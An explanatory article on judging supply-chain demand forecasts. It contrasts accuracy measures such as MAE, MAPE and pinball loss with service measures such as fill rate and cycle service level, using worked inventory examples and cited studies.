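# Service Level and Forecast Accuracy as Measures of Supply-Chain Demand Forecasts

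## How a demand forecast becomes stock on a shelf

A demand forecast is an estimate of how much of a product customers will ask for over a coming period. Shops, factories and spare-parts depots depend on forecasts because goods take days or months to arrive, so buyers have to order them before customers ask for them. Two common measures for judging a forecast are forecast accuracy and service level. Forecast accuracy is how close the forecasts come to actual demand, on some measure of error. Service level is the general name for any measure of how well a company meets demand from the stock it holds, which depends on the forecast. The two often disagree about which forecast is better.

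In a simple example, a planner stocks one type of hydraulic filter for a repair workshop. Over ten months the mechanics asked for 0, 3, 0, 0, 5, 0, 2, 0, 0 and 0 filters. The planner has two forecasting models. Model A predicts half a filter every month and model B predicts one and a half. The average absolute error is 1.2 filters a month for A and 1.6 for B, so A is more accurate. The planner checks the stock at the end of each month, waits one month for a delivery, and keeps just enough to cover two months of forecast demand, which is one filter under model A and three under model B. The workshop can then supply 3 of the 10 filters requested with A's stock and 8 with B's.

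Few planners would stock only the forecast amount, as in this example. Adding three extra filters to both targets would narrow the gap to 9 filters against 10, and model B always ties up more money in stock, but stocking to the more accurate model would still serve fewer people.

*Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, 2026) reports a similar result for real parts. It compared 38 forecasting methods on the stock of a logistics contractor that supplies spare parts for its customers' equipment. A weighted moving average, which averages the last few months and gives the recent ones more weight, had the lowest error. Croston's method, which estimates the typical size of a demand and divides it by the typical gap between demands, ranked 35th. The study then fed each forecast into the same stocking rule and replayed 20,330 customer orders. Stock based on the moving average completed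 55.8% of the orders, while stock based on Croston's method completed 85.8% but was about 48% larger.

### One replenishment cycle

Companies plan by stock-keeping unit (SKU), any item they count separately. A 500-gram bag of coffee and a one-kilogram bag of the same coffee are two SKUs. According to the textbook chapter *Choice under uncertainty*, a large retailer may have to forecast more than 20,000 SKUs every day for hundreds of stores. Because there are so many forecasts, a fixed rule usually turns each one into an order without anyone looking at it.

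The demand forecast for the 500-gram bag in one shop is 40 bags a week. The shop reviews its stock every Monday morning, so the review interval is one week. The lead time, from placing an order to receiving it, is two weeks.

The bags on the shop's shelf, the bags already on their way, and the bags it orders this Monday have to last three weeks, because the shop's next chance to order is a week away and that order will take two weeks to arrive. This span, the lead time plus the review interval, is called the protection period. At 40 bags a week, expected demand over it is 3 × 40 = 120 bags.

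If the shop aimed for exactly 120 bags, it would run short about half the time, so it adds 30 bags of safety stock, which is stock held above expected demand to absorb forecast error. The total, 150, is the order-up-to level. At each review, the shop adds up its stock on hand and on order, subtracts anything it owes customers, and orders enough to bring the result up to 150. This Monday it has 55 bags on the shelf and 45 arriving next Monday, which makes 100, so it orders 50.

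If customers then buy exactly 40 bags a week, the stock on the shelf falls from 55 bags to 15 by the end of the first week. The delivery of 45 raises it to 60, and the second week's sales reduce it to 20. Today's order of 50 then arrives, bringing the stock to 70, and the third week's sales leave the safety stock of 30 just before the next delivery. If customers instead ask for 165 bags over the three weeks, the shop will be at least 15 short, because the starting stock and the two deliveries total only 150.

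This calculation multiplies the forecast by the length of the protection period. In the simulations of Chin and colleagues, the lead time is six months and the review interval is one month, so the protection period is seven months, and a forecast that is one unit a month too low reduces the order-up-to level by seven units. A small forecast error that is always in the same direction can therefore cause a large shortage or surplus of stock when deliveries are slow.

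### What happens when the shelf is empty

When an item is out of stock, some customers wait for it. The company records a backorder, fills it from the next delivery, and has to count it when working out how much to order. Other customers go elsewhere, and the company loses the sale.

Forecasting studies differ in whether unmet demand waits or is lost, and this affects what their results mean. *Evaluating Forecast Performance in an Inventory Control System* (Gardner, 1990) studied a military supply system in which units waited for their parts, so the natural measure of service was the average delay in days. In the VN2 Inventory Planning Challenge, a contest in which entrants placed weekly orders for 599 combinations of store and grocery product, all unmet demand was lost. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes the winning entry.

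Lost sales also distort the data. If 15 people each want a bag of coffee and the shop has 10, the till records 10 sales. In the VN2 data, about 10.6% of the weekly observations came from weeks when the product was out of stock, and all of them showed zero sales. A model that treats those zeros as real demand will forecast too little, the shop will order too little, and the resulting stockouts will add more zeros to the data. Szabłowski treated the out-of-stock weeks as missing data.

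### How much to stock

So far this section has not explained how the 30 bags of safety stock were chosen. A point forecast, which is a single figure such as 120, is not enough to choose that number sensibly. A probabilistic forecast gives a range of possible demands and the probability of each. It can be used to find a quantile forecast, the level that demand will stay at or below with a stated probability. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* that order-up-to levels and safety stocks depend on particular quantiles of demand, which a point forecast doesn't supply.

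Which quantile to use is an old question with a neat answer. It goes by the name of the newsvendor problem, after the newspaper seller who must decide in the morning how many copies to buy. Let Q be the quantity stocked, h the cost of each unit left over and b the cost of each unit short. Write F(Q) for the probability that demand is Q or less. Now consider stocking one more unit. With probability 1 − F(Q) a customer wants it, and it saves b. With probability F(Q) nobody does, and it costs h. The extra unit is worth having as long as

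b × (1 − F(Q)) > h × F(Q),

so the best quantity is the one at which the two sides are equal:

F(Q) = b / (b + h).

The right-hand side is the critical ratio. For goods that come in whole units, Q is the smallest quantity at which F(Q) reaches the ratio. With a holding cost of 1 and a shortage cost of 9, the ratio is 9/10 and the target is the 90% quantile of demand. At that stock level, the last unit sits idle in nine periods out of ten, costing 9 in all, and sells in the other, saving 9.

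In the coffee example, suppose demand over the three weeks follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 23.4. Its 90% quantile is 150. A shop would choose the 30 bags of safety stock if it thought being one bag short cost nine times as much as having one left over.

*Choice under uncertainty* gives an example with more lopsided costs. A baker makes bagels for 10 cents each, sells them for $1.50 and gives away any left at the end of the day. An unsold bagel costs 10 cents and a missed sale costs $1.40 of profit, so the critical ratio is 1.40/1.50, or about 93%. If daily demand has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80, the baker should make about 618 bagels. The forecast is still 500, and the baker makes the other 118 because demand is uncertain and a missed sale costs more than an unsold bagel.

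For goods that a shop can sell later, such as coffee, h becomes the cost of carrying a unit over to the next period, and the relevant demand is the total over the protection period. The rule still works well when customers wait for backorders, but with lost sales and a long lead time it is only a useful approximation. VN2 charged entrants 1.0 for each lost sale and 0.2 for each unit left at the end of a week, which gives a critical ratio of about 0.83.

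Storage and depreciation are fairly easy to cost, but b is harder to estimate because the cost of a disappointed customer depends on what that customer does next. The same textbook chapter cites research on a mail-order business in which the indirect costs of a stockout, from other items not bought and later business lost, were almost twice the lost revenue itself. Many companies avoid estimating b by setting a service target directly, but the target still implies a relative cost. A planner who stocks to the 90% quantile is acting as if a shortage cost nine times as much as a leftover. The 90% is the chance of getting through a cycle without a stockout, and the same stock would score differently on other service measures.

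### Intermittent and lumpy demand

A bell curve describes coffee sales reasonably well, but it poorly describes demand for the hydraulic filter, which was zero in seven months out of ten. If we take those ten months as the distribution, the median monthly demand is 0, the mean is 1 and the 90% quantile is 3. Someone who has to give a single forecast could defend either the median or the mean, but neither helps much in deciding how many filters to stock.

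Intermittent demand is demand that is zero in many periods. Spare parts are the standard example, and Boylan and Syntetos (2021) write in *Intermittent Demand Forecasting* that this often makes them the hardest items to forecast. Zeros make up 70% of the monthly figures in the contractor's data that Chin and colleagues used, and 90% in a public dataset of Royal Air Force parts. Zeros can also be common in grocery sales. About 43% of the weekly sales figures in VN2 were zero, partly because of empty shelves.

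Two numbers describe such a series. The first is the average number of periods between demands. The filter had demand in three months out of ten, so its interval is about 3.3 months. The second is the squared coefficient of variation of the demand sizes, which is the variance of the nonzero demands divided by the square of their mean. For sizes of 3, 5 and 2 this is about 0.14. If the three demands had been 1, 8 and 1, the total would be the same but the figure would be 0.98, and demand would be much harder to plan for. The usual cut-offs, 1.32 for the interval and 0.49 for the squared coefficient of variation, divide items into four classes. They come from *On the categorization of demand patterns* (Syntetos, Boylan and Croston, 2005), which tested them on 3,000 series from the car industry.

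| Class | Average interval between demands | Squared coefficient of variation | Series out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1.32 or less | 0.49 or less | 1,271 |
| Erratic | 1.32 or less | above 0.49 | 441 |
| Intermittent | above 1.32 | 0.49 or less | 974 |
| Lumpy | above 1.32 | above 0.49 | 314 |

(Confusingly, "intermittent" is the name of one class and also the everyday word for both classes with long intervals.)

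Earlier schemes had set their cut-offs by managerial judgement or to suit one particular dataset. Syntetos and colleagues derived theirs by calculating the theoretical mean squared error, the average of the squared forecast errors, for three forecasting methods and finding where one method's error falls below another's. The three included Croston's method and a version of it that Syntetos and Boylan had corrected for bias. The corrected version has the lower error whenever the interval is above 1.32 or the squared coefficient of variation is above 0.49. When both are below these values, neither method always has the lower error. The researchers assigned that region to Croston's method because its error there was usually lower, or only slightly higher.

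The line between "smooth" and "intermittent" demand marks where one formula becomes more accurate than another. The researchers acknowledged that they had not considered stock or service when drawing it, and added that any such classification is ultimately meant to improve customer service or reduce stock.

### How accuracy became the yardstick

Accuracy became the usual way to choose a forecasting method because anyone with a file of past forecasts and past demand can calculate it, without first agreeing on a shortage cost, a lead time or a stocking rule. Forecasting competitions reinforced the habit. The M competition of 1982 and M3 in 2000 covered more than 4,000 series between them but scored methods only on their forecasts, as Petropoulos, Wang and Disney (2019) note in *The inventory performance of forecasting methods*. Inventory researchers had doubts early on. Croston showed in 1972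 that forecast errors can badly distort a company's projections of customer service, and Gardner argued in 1990 that the usual competition design would not persuade managers to adopt a new model. In the military system Gardner studied, the standard percentage error was undefined for many items because they had periods of zero demand, and its average could not be used to estimate inventory investment or delay. Gardner instead simulated nine years of daily operations, but still expected that smaller errors would generally mean less stock for the same service. Syntetos, Nikolopoulos and Boylan (2010), in *Judging the judges through accuracy-implication metrics*, cited several research projects in which the efficiency of an inventory system did not follow directly from standard accuracy measures. Yet Acar and Gardner (2012), in *Forecasting method selection in a global supply chain*, found that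 few studies had chosen a forecasting method by its effect on operations.

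## Choosing a service measure

The workshop that keeps up to three hydraulic filters could report three different service levels for the same ten months. Mechanics asked for 10 filters in total, in only three of those months, and the workshop was short once, by two filters. It had no shortage in nine of the ten months, a service level of 90%. It supplied 8 of the 10 filters immediately, which gives 80%. If each month's demand came from a single mechanic, two of the three mechanics got everything they asked for, which gives 67%.

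A planner comparing forecasts has to know which service measure a target refers to, because reaching "90% service" can take several times as much stock on one measure as on another.

### Cycles, units and time

The formulas are simplest for a stocking rule slightly different from the coffee shop's. The planner watches the stock continuously and orders a fixed quantity Q whenever the stock on hand plus the stock on order, minus backorders, falls to a fixed reorder point r. The order arrives after the lead time. Customers wait for anything that is out of stock. A replenishment cycle runs from one delivery to the next, and the item runs out if demand during the lead time, D, is greater than r.

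The cycle service level is the share of cycles that pass without a stockout:

cycle service level = P(D ≤ r) = F(r),

where F(r) is the probability that lead-time demand is r or less. Vandeput (2020), in *Inventory Optimization*, gives the example of a company with weekly cycles and a cycle service level of 95%. It has enough stock in 19 weeks out of 20, but the figure gives no idea of how much demand goes unmet in the twentieth. A shortage of one bag of coffee counts the same as a shortage of a hundred. The length of the cycle matters too. At 95%, a shop with weekly cycles runs out two or three times a year, and a shop with yearly cycles runs out once in twenty years. For intermittent items the measure can also be flattering, since a period with no demand can't have a shortage. Seven of the workshop's nine good months were like that.

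The fill rate is the share of units demanded that is supplied at once from stock:

fill rate = 1 − (expected units short per cycle) / (expected demand per cycle).

Disney, Gaalman and colleagues (2014), in *Fill rate in a periodic review Order-Up-To policy*, compare the two measures to counting wet days and measuring how much rain falls. The fill rate doesn't show whether a shortage affected many customers or only one, or how long customers waited. Teunter, Syntetos and Babai (2017) point out in *Stock keeping unit fill rate specification* that a company that cared only about its fill rate would have no reason to deliver a backordered unit, because that unit has already counted as a failure.

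The third measure, the ready rate, is the share of time during which there is stock on the shelf. Escalona, Araya and colleagues (2021), in *On the Shortage Control in a Continuous Review (Q, r) Inventory Policy*, calculate it from the total of stock on hand and on order, less backorders. Over a long period this total is equally likely to be anywhere between r and r + Q. If it is y now, there will be stock on the shelf one lead time from now as long as demand in the meantime is less than y. Averaging over all the possible values of y gives

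ready rate = (1/Q) × ∫ F(y) dy, with y running from r to r + Q.

F(y) is never smaller than F(r) over that range, so the ready rate is at least as high as the cycle service level. When demand is a steady flow, or when customers arrive at random and buy one unit each, the ready rate also equals the fill rate, because the share of time with stock on the shelf equals the share of units supplied from stock. This equality does not hold when demand is lumpy, because an order can be larger than the stock on the shelf. When a mechanic asked for five filters, the workshop had some in stock but was two short.

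The names of the measures can also cause confusion. Cycle service is also called α, P1 or Type I service, and the fill rate is also called β, P2 or Type II service, but Escalona and colleagues use a plain α for the ready rate. According to *Understanding the Relationship between Fill Rate, Demand Distribution, and Modelling Uncertainty*, researchers often use cycle service because the mathematics is simple, while companies more often use the fill rate because it is closer to what they need.

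### From cycle service to fill rate

Suppose lead-time demand is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reorder point is r = μ + zσ, where z is the safety stock measured in standard deviations. The cycle service level is then Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is z or less.

The expected shortage adds up every possible excess of demand over the reorder point, weighted by its probability density f(x):

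expected shortage = ∫ (x − r) f(x) dx, with x running from r to infinity.

Substituting x = μ + σy turns x − r into σ(y − z), and f(x) dx into φ(y) dy, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. This gives

expected shortage = σ × ∫ (y − z) φ(y) dy = σ × L(z), with y running from z to infinity.

L(z) is the normal loss function. Its integral splits into two parts. The integral of yφ(y) from z upwards is φ(z), because the derivative of φ(y) is −yφ(y). The integral of zφ(y) is z times the probability of exceeding z. Therefore

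L(z) = φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z)).

Since customers wait for their backorders, the company eventually supplies every unit they ask for, and demand per cycle must average Q. The standard approximation follows, and a teaching note called *Note on Inventory Service Levels* reaches it by the same route:

fill rate ≈ 1 − σL(z)/Q.

If an item's lead-time demand has a standard deviation of 30 and its reorder point equals mean demand, there is no safety stock, z is 0, and the cycle service level is 50%. L(0) is 0.399, so the expected shortage is 30 × 0.399, or about 12 units per cycle. If the planner orders 200 units at a time, 12 of every 200 units are late and the fill rate is about 94%. If the planner orders 50 at a time, nearly a quarter of demand is late. Raising the cycle service level to 90% requires a z of 1.28, where L(z) is 0.047.

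| Cycle service level | Expected shortage per cycle | Fill rate, ordering 200 at a time | Fill rate, ordering 50 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.0 units | 94.0% | 76.1% |
| 90% | 1.4 units | 99.3% | 97.2% |

With the larger order quantity, the item goes through a quarter as many cycles for the same sales, so it has fewer chances to run out. A company that buys in bulk can therefore have a respectable fill rate with no safety stock. Forecast quality also matters less. Moving from 50% to 90% cycle service adds about 5 percentage points to the fill rate with the larger order quantity and 21 with the smaller one.

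For a shop that reviews its stock at fixed intervals, σ becomes the standard deviation of demand over the protection period and Q becomes average demand in one review interval. The coffee shop sold 40 bags a week and stocked to the 90% quantile of three-week demand, which had a standard deviation of 23.4 bags. Its expected shortage was 23.4 × 0.047, or 1.1 bags a week, so its fill rate was about 97%.

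### When the approximation fails

When a delivery is too small to clear all the backorders, the remainder carry over into the next cycle, and the formula counts them again. The error is negligible when service is high and orders are large. It grows when service is low, when orders are small compared with the variation in demand, or when the lead time is much longer than the review interval. In the example with 50% cycle service, reducing the order quantity to 10 units would give an impossible fill rate of 1 − 12/10, or −20%.

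The appendix to Teunter and colleagues' paper gives a formula that removes the double counting by subtracting the backorders that remain after the delivery:

fill rate = 1 − σ × (L(z) − L(z + Q/σ)) / Q.

With an order quantity of 10 this gives 57%. With 50 it gives 77% instead of 76%, and with 200 the correction is too small to notice.

Both formulas assume that demand in one period is unrelated to demand in the next. If busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks, the stock level varies more than the formulas allow for. Disney and colleagues derive a fill rate for such correlated demand and supply a spreadsheet function, since it has to be computed numerically. The bell curve is also a poor description of intermittent demand. A customer who takes several units at once can push the stock well below the reorder point before the planner orders more, so the cycle starts with less than r.

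When unmet demand is lost, demand per cycle is the order quantity Q plus the units lost, so dividing the shortage by Q alone makes service look worse than it is. With the larger denominator, the usual calculation gives the share of all units supplied over a long run, and a planner who has promised customers a percentage of units should use it. Babiloni and Guijarro (2020), in *Fill Rate*, also use the larger denominator but argue that the usual calculation is biased. Their alternative works out the share of demand served in each cycle and then averages the cycles, so a quiet cycle counts as much as a busy one. In one of their examples, demand averages 2 units a period, the lead time is 3 periods, the order quantity is 6 and the reorder point is 4. The usual calculation gives a fill rate of 73% and theirs gives 78%, so a planner aiming for 75% would raise the reorder point to 5 under the usual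 calculation but leave it at 4 under theirs.

### Orders with several lines

A customer's order often lists several items, each on its own line. The complete-order fill rate is the share of orders in which every requested item is supplied on time. Let F be 1 for a line that the company fills completely and on time, and 0 for any other line. For N orders,

complete-order fill rate = (1/N) × Σ min(F₁, F₂, …, Fₖ),

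where the sum runs over the orders and k is the number of lines in each. The minimum is 1 only if every line succeeds.

If an order has five lines and each has an independent 95% chance of being filled, the chance of a complete order is 0.95⁵, or 77%. With ten lines it is 60%. To complete 95% of five-line orders, the company would have to fill about 99% of lines.

Stockouts of different items are rarely quite independent. Parts that mechanics use in the same repair tend to run out together after a busy month, which concentrates the failures in fewer orders. The share of complete orders could be anywhere from 75%, if no two of the five items were ever out together, to 95%, if all five always ran out at the same time. The item figures alone can't narrow that range. *On the Order Fill Rate in a Multi-Item, Base-Stock Inventory System* (Song, 1998) gives an exact calculation for items with related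 demand, as well as simpler bounds for companies that have only item-level data.

The 95% in this example is a share of lines, which can differ greatly from a share of units. If ten customers each ask for ten units and each receive nine, the fill rate is 90% and no order is complete. If a company supplies nine single-unit orders and none of a tenth order for eleven units, 90% of orders are complete but the fill rate is 45%. Larsen and Thorstenson (2014) recommend the order-based measure when the aim is to fill complete customer orders. Under that measure, an order delivered with one item missing counts as incomplete, even if the customer could have used the rest.

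The spare-parts study by Chin and colleagues shows how much item and order figures can differ. They measured the share of orders supplied in full and, for each part, the share of periods with demand in which it was supplied in full. An adjustment to one forecasting model raised the item-level figure from 77.5% to 92%, but raised the order-level figure only from 54% to 63%. Some of the difference comes from the rules of the two simulations. A customer could take some of the quantity requested when parts were scored separately, but when orders were scored, a customer whose order the depot couldn't complete took nothing, and the parts stayed in stock for the next customer.

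### On time, in full

Retailers commonly judge suppliers on whether deliveries arrive on time and in full (OTIF), a measure with no single formula. In *Defining ‘on-time, in-full’ in the consumer sector*, Davies, Lal and colleagues (2019) surveyed 24 large retailers and manufacturers operating in North America. Most agreed on the basics, but they had no common view of how early or late a delivery could be and still count as on time. In one of the paper's examples, an order covers 100 cases on three lines. The manufacturer delivers two lines in full and 10 of the 20 cases on the third, all on time. The delivery scores 90% by cases, 66% by lines and zero by orders.

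About four in five of the companies preferred to count cases. Two-thirds preferred to measure lateness against the date the retailer had requested, but no more than 26% agreed on any one definition of the acceptable delivery window. Davies and colleagues proposed a standard: the percentage of cases ordered that arrive by the requested date, with an allowance for arriving one day early. The industry has not settled on it. McKinsey's *Great service—but who’s paying?*, a later survey of 28 consumer-goods companies, found that some retailers had moved from counting cases to counting lines or orders. It also found that 85% of the companies had at least one major customer that had switched from requested dates to scheduled or committed ones. If a retailer requests delivery on Monday and the supplier promises Thursday and delivers on Thursday, the delivery is on time by the committed date but three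 days late by the requested one.

OTIF is a poor way to choose between forecasts, because much of it depends on things other than stock. Davies and colleagues list seven stages at which deliveries typically become late, including finding a carrier, booking a dock and the journey itself. Together, delays at these stages reduce the share of deliveries that arrive on time to 61%. A better forecast would do little to prevent most of these delays. Someone judging a forecast by OTIF would first have to separate the failures caused by missing stock from those caused by transport.

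### One figure for many items

A company with thousands of SKUs usually reports a single service level, and the way it averages them changes the answer. Teunter and colleagues give an example with three items:

| Item | Price | Units demanded | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70 | 99% |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 95% |
| 3 | 23 | 10 | 77% |

The overall fill rate can be correctly averaged in three ways. Weighted by units, it is 96%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen unit was in stock. The simple average of the three items is 90%, which treats a slow-moving item as equal to a fast one. Weighted by the value of demand, the fill rate is 85%, because the expensive third item accounts for more than half of that value. This last average is the share of potential revenue that the company could serve immediately.

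The choice affects what a planner will do to reach a target. The fill rates in the table come from a rule that Teunter and colleagues derived for meeting a unit-weighted target cheaply. Each item's permitted shortfall is proportional to its price:

item fill rate = 1 − (1 − overall target) × (item price / average price),

where the average price is itself weighted by units demanded. Safety stock for cheap items costs little, so they get more of it. The researchers applied the rule to the stock of a supplier of textile-machine parts, a retailer of bike and car parts, and a Dutch do-it-yourself retailer, with overall targets of 95%, 97% and 99%. They calculated that it would reduce the value of the stock by 27% to 70%, compared with giving every item the same fill rate.

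Those savings are large, but they come with worse service for customers who want expensive items. At the 95% target, many of the textile-machine parts had a fill rate below 50%. Teunter and colleagues warn that the share of revenue served from stock may be much lower than the overall fill rate, and that customers who often order expensive, slow-moving items may get poor service. When they required every item to have a fill rate of at least 90%, the savings fell to between 7% and 31%.

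Averages over customers can mislead in the same way. Chin and colleagues also calculated a complete-order fill rate for each of the 41 equipment fleets the contractor served. With one forecasting method, the contractor completed 79% of all orders, but only 56% of the fleets had at least 80% of their orders completed.

### Matching the measure to the promise

The fill rate suits a shop or wholesaler whose customers will take what is available, since each missing unit does about the same harm. When a repair can't begin until every part has arrived, the complete-order fill rate is closer to what the customer experiences. Cycle service is the right measure when any shortage, however small, leads to the same expensive response, such as stopping a production line or chartering a plane. A ready rate suits emergency supplies that someone might need at any moment. Customers who are willing to wait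 care most about how long they wait, which none of these measures records, so a company that serves them should also report the average wait. A retailer that books lorries into a warehouse needs OTIF, and the agreement should specify the unit of counting, the date and the delivery window.

Confusing the measures is expensive because the same target can require very different amounts of safety stock. Suppose a manager asks for "95% service" on the item in the worked example, whose lead-time demand has a standard deviation of 30. If this means cycle service, the item needs 49 units of safety stock whatever the order quantity. If it means fill rate, the item needs 30 units when the planner orders 50 at a time, and only 4 when the planner orders 200.

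Escalona and colleagues measured the size of this mistake on 10,000 randomly generated cases, modelled on fast-moving goods with normally distributed demand. For each case, they found the cheapest stocking rule that would meet a given target. The rules that met a 95% fill rate had an average cycle service level of only about 56%, so a company that used them after promising 95% cycle service would run out in nearly half of its cycles. The average would have been lower still if the study had allowed negative safety stock. The rules that met 95% cycle service had an average fill rate of 99.6%, so a company that used them after promising only a 95% fill rate would pay for stock it didn't need.

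Planning software can convert a target fill rate into a cycle service level. The usual version of the guaranteed service model, a method for placing safety stock across a network of factories and warehouses, takes a cycle service level as its target. *Extensions to the Guaranteed Service Model for Industrial Applications* (2023) adds a constraint that finds the lowest cycle service level that achieves a chosen fill rate. Without this conversion, readers can easily misread a comparison of forecasts. If a simulation of the coffee shop has a 90% cycle service target and produces a 97% fill rate, the two figures describe the same stock, so the higher one does not mean that the forecast did better than planned.

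## Choosing an accuracy measure

Accuracy measures can rank the same models differently from each other, as well as from service measures. Suppose a part sells 3 units in a month with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, so its mean demand is 0.9 units a month. A model that always forecasts 0 has a mean absolute error of 0.9, because it misses by 3 units in 30% of months. A model that always forecasts the true mean has a mean absolute error of 1.26, which is 40% higher. The ranking reverses under mean squared error, which is 2.7 for the zero forecast and 1.89 for the true mean.

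Both results are correct. The median of demand, which is 0 for this part, minimizes the average absolute error, and the mean minimizes the average squared error. A planner who picks an accuracy measure is therefore also choosing which feature of demand to forecast.

### Bias, absolute error and squared error

Let x be the forecast for a period, y the demand and n the number of periods. The error is x − y, so a positive error means that the forecast was too high. Some forecasters subtract the other way round, and anyone comparing bias figures from two teams should check which convention each one uses. The basic measures are

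bias = (1/n) × Σ (x − y)

mean absolute error (MAE) = (1/n) × Σ |x − y|

mean squared error (MSE) = (1/n) × Σ (x − y)²

root mean squared error (RMSE) = √MSE.

The RMSE is in the same units as demand, and for a single item it ranks forecasts in the same order as the MSE.

A biased forecast can be more accurate than an unbiased one. In an example from the textbook chapter *Error measures*, demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. A constant forecast of 11 has no bias and an MAE of 1. A forecast that follows the zigzag but is always half a unit too low has a bias of −0.5 and an MAE of 0.5. If demand in one of the low months had been 20 instead of 10, the biased forecast would still have the lower MAE (1.5 against 1.8), but the constant forecast would have the lower MSE (9 against 11.25). Squaring gives that one large error most of the weight, which is useful if demand could reach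 20 again but unhelpful if someone mistyped the figure.

To check whether a bias is more than chance, planners often calculate the tracking signal, which is the running total of errors divided by the MAE. A common rule of thumb is to treat values that stay outside ±4 as evidence of bias. This rule is unreliable for intermittent demand. If the monthly part has a correct forecast of 0.9 and then no demand for five months, the tracking signal is 5. The chance of no demand in any given five months is 17%.

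### The mean and the median

For a constant forecast x, the expected squared error is the variance of demand plus (x − mean)², so the mean is the best constant forecast. The monthly part has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 1.89, so forecasting zero gives an expected squared error of 1.89 + 0.9² = 2.7.

Raising a forecast x slightly increases the absolute error if demand is at or below x, which has probability F(x), and reduces it otherwise. It therefore lowers the expected absolute error only while F(x) is below one half, so the median is the best forecast by this measure. For the monthly part, F(0) is already 0.7, so any increase from zero makes the MAE worse.

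*Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022) notes that a flat zero is often the best forecast on MAE when demand is highly intermittent, though a stocking rule that relied on it would hold only safety stock. When customers arrive at random and buy one unit each, demand follows a Poisson distribution, and *Scaling-aware rating of Poisson-limited demand forecasts* (2022) points out that its median jumps from 0 to 1 as the mean passes 0.693. Because the median is the best forecast on MAE, the best forecast is 0 for a product that sells an average of 0.69 units a day and 1 for a product that averages 0.70.

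Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated forecasters who weren't told how they would be scored. They forecast a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. A "statistician" who knew the process behind the price forecast its true mean each day, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error. The pessimist had the lowest absolute error, though only narrowly (0.96 against 0.97), and by far the lowest absolute percentage error. The optimist had the lowest error when Gneiting divided the errors by the forecast instead of the outcome. A fourth forecaster, who knew both the process and the measure in advance, won or tied on all four measures. Gneiting concludes that anyone requesting a point forecast should either announce the measure beforehand or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or a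 quantile, and use a measure that suits it.

*Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (Kolassa, 2020) made the same case after M4, another forecasting competition. A later commentary, *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), repeats one of its examples, a skewed demand distribution with a mean of 2. The best forecast for that distribution is 2 when accuracy is measured by squared error, 1.678 by absolute error and 0.693 by absolute percentage error.

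The choice of measure may matter less when a company only wants to know which method does best on average over many items. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical study that ranked methods by average accuracy and found only small discrepancies between measures. The mean and median are equal when demand is symmetric, so large discrepancies are most likely for skewed and intermittent items.

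### Percentage errors

A planner can't sensibly average raw errors over thousands of SKUs, because the fastest sellers would dominate the result. The usual remedy is the mean absolute percentage error:

MAPE = (1/n) × Σ |x − y| / y.

Gneiting lists three surveys of businesses, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used absolute percentage errors.

The forecast with the lowest MAPE is usually too low. *Error measures* illustrates this with a die, whose average roll is 3.5. Forecasting 3.5 every time gives a MAPE of 71%, forecasting 3 gives 61%, and forecasting 2 gives 52%. If the forecast is 3.5 and the roll is 1, the error is 250%, whereas a forecast that is too low can never be wrong by more than 100%. Gneiting's general rule is to divide the probability of each outcome by its size and take the median of the resulting distribution. For the die, the weights are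 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on through 1/6. They add up to 2.45, and the running total passes half of that at 2, so 2 is the best forecast on MAPE.

When demand is zero, the percentage error is undefined, and some software leaves those periods out. For the monthly part, this would leave only the months with sales of 3, so a constant forecast of 3 would have a MAPE of 0% even though it predicted more than three times the actual demand. A "symmetric" version, sMAPE, divides the error by the average of forecast and demand. When demand is zero, any positive forecast has an sMAPE error of 200%, whether the forecast was 1 or 1,000.

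The volume-weighted form adds up the errors before dividing:

wMAPE = Σ |x − y| / Σ y = MAE / mean demand.

wMAPE is undefined only if total demand is zero, as *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) notes, and low-demand periods do not dominate it. For a single item, though, it is the MAE divided by mean demand, so the median forecast still minimizes it. For the monthly part, forecasting zero gives a wMAPE of 100%, while forecasting the true mean gives 140%.

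### Scaled errors

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing by a different quantity. Their mean absolute scaled error (MASE) compares the MAE with the average error that a naive forecast, which repeats the previous period's demand, would have made on the historical data used to fit the model. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) does the same with squared errors:

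MASE = MAE / (average of |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| over the history)

RMSSE = √(MSE / (average of (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)² over the history)).

Both work for items with many zeros, as long as demand changed at least once during the history. A MASE above 1 isn't necessarily bad, because the denominator is based on one-period-ahead forecasts, and forecasting several periods ahead is harder. *Error measures* cites a study in which competitive methods had a MASE of 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data.

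Scaling makes items comparable but does not change the best forecast for each one, which is the median for MASE and the mean for RMSSE. *Evaluating predictive count data distributions in retail sales forecasting* (Kolassa, 2016) describes the MAE, MASE and wMAPE as "inherently unsuitable for count data" (whole numbers, such as units sold). The organisers of the M5 competition asked for point forecasts of 42,840 series of Walmart sales (*M5 accuracy competition*, 2020). Much of this demand was intermittent, and the organisers used RMSSE.

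### Pinball loss and the cost of stock

A stock target is usually a high quantile of demand, well above both the mean and the median. The measure for quantile forecasts is the pinball loss. For a quantile level α, such as 0.9, it is

α × (y − x) if demand exceeds the forecast, and

(1 − α) × (x − y) otherwise.

At the 90% level, a unit of under-forecasting counts nine times as much as a unit of over-forecasting. By the same argument as for the newsvendor rule, the best forecast is the α quantile, where F(x) = α. At the 50% level, the pinball loss is half the absolute error.

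The table gives the long-run scores of three constant forecasts for the monthly part.

| Measure | Always 0 | Always 0.9 | Always 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −0.9 | 0 | +2.1 |
| MAE | 0.90 | 1.26 | 2.10 |
| RMSE | 1.64 | 1.37 | 2.51 |
| MAPE, leaving out months with no demand | 100% | 70% | 0% |
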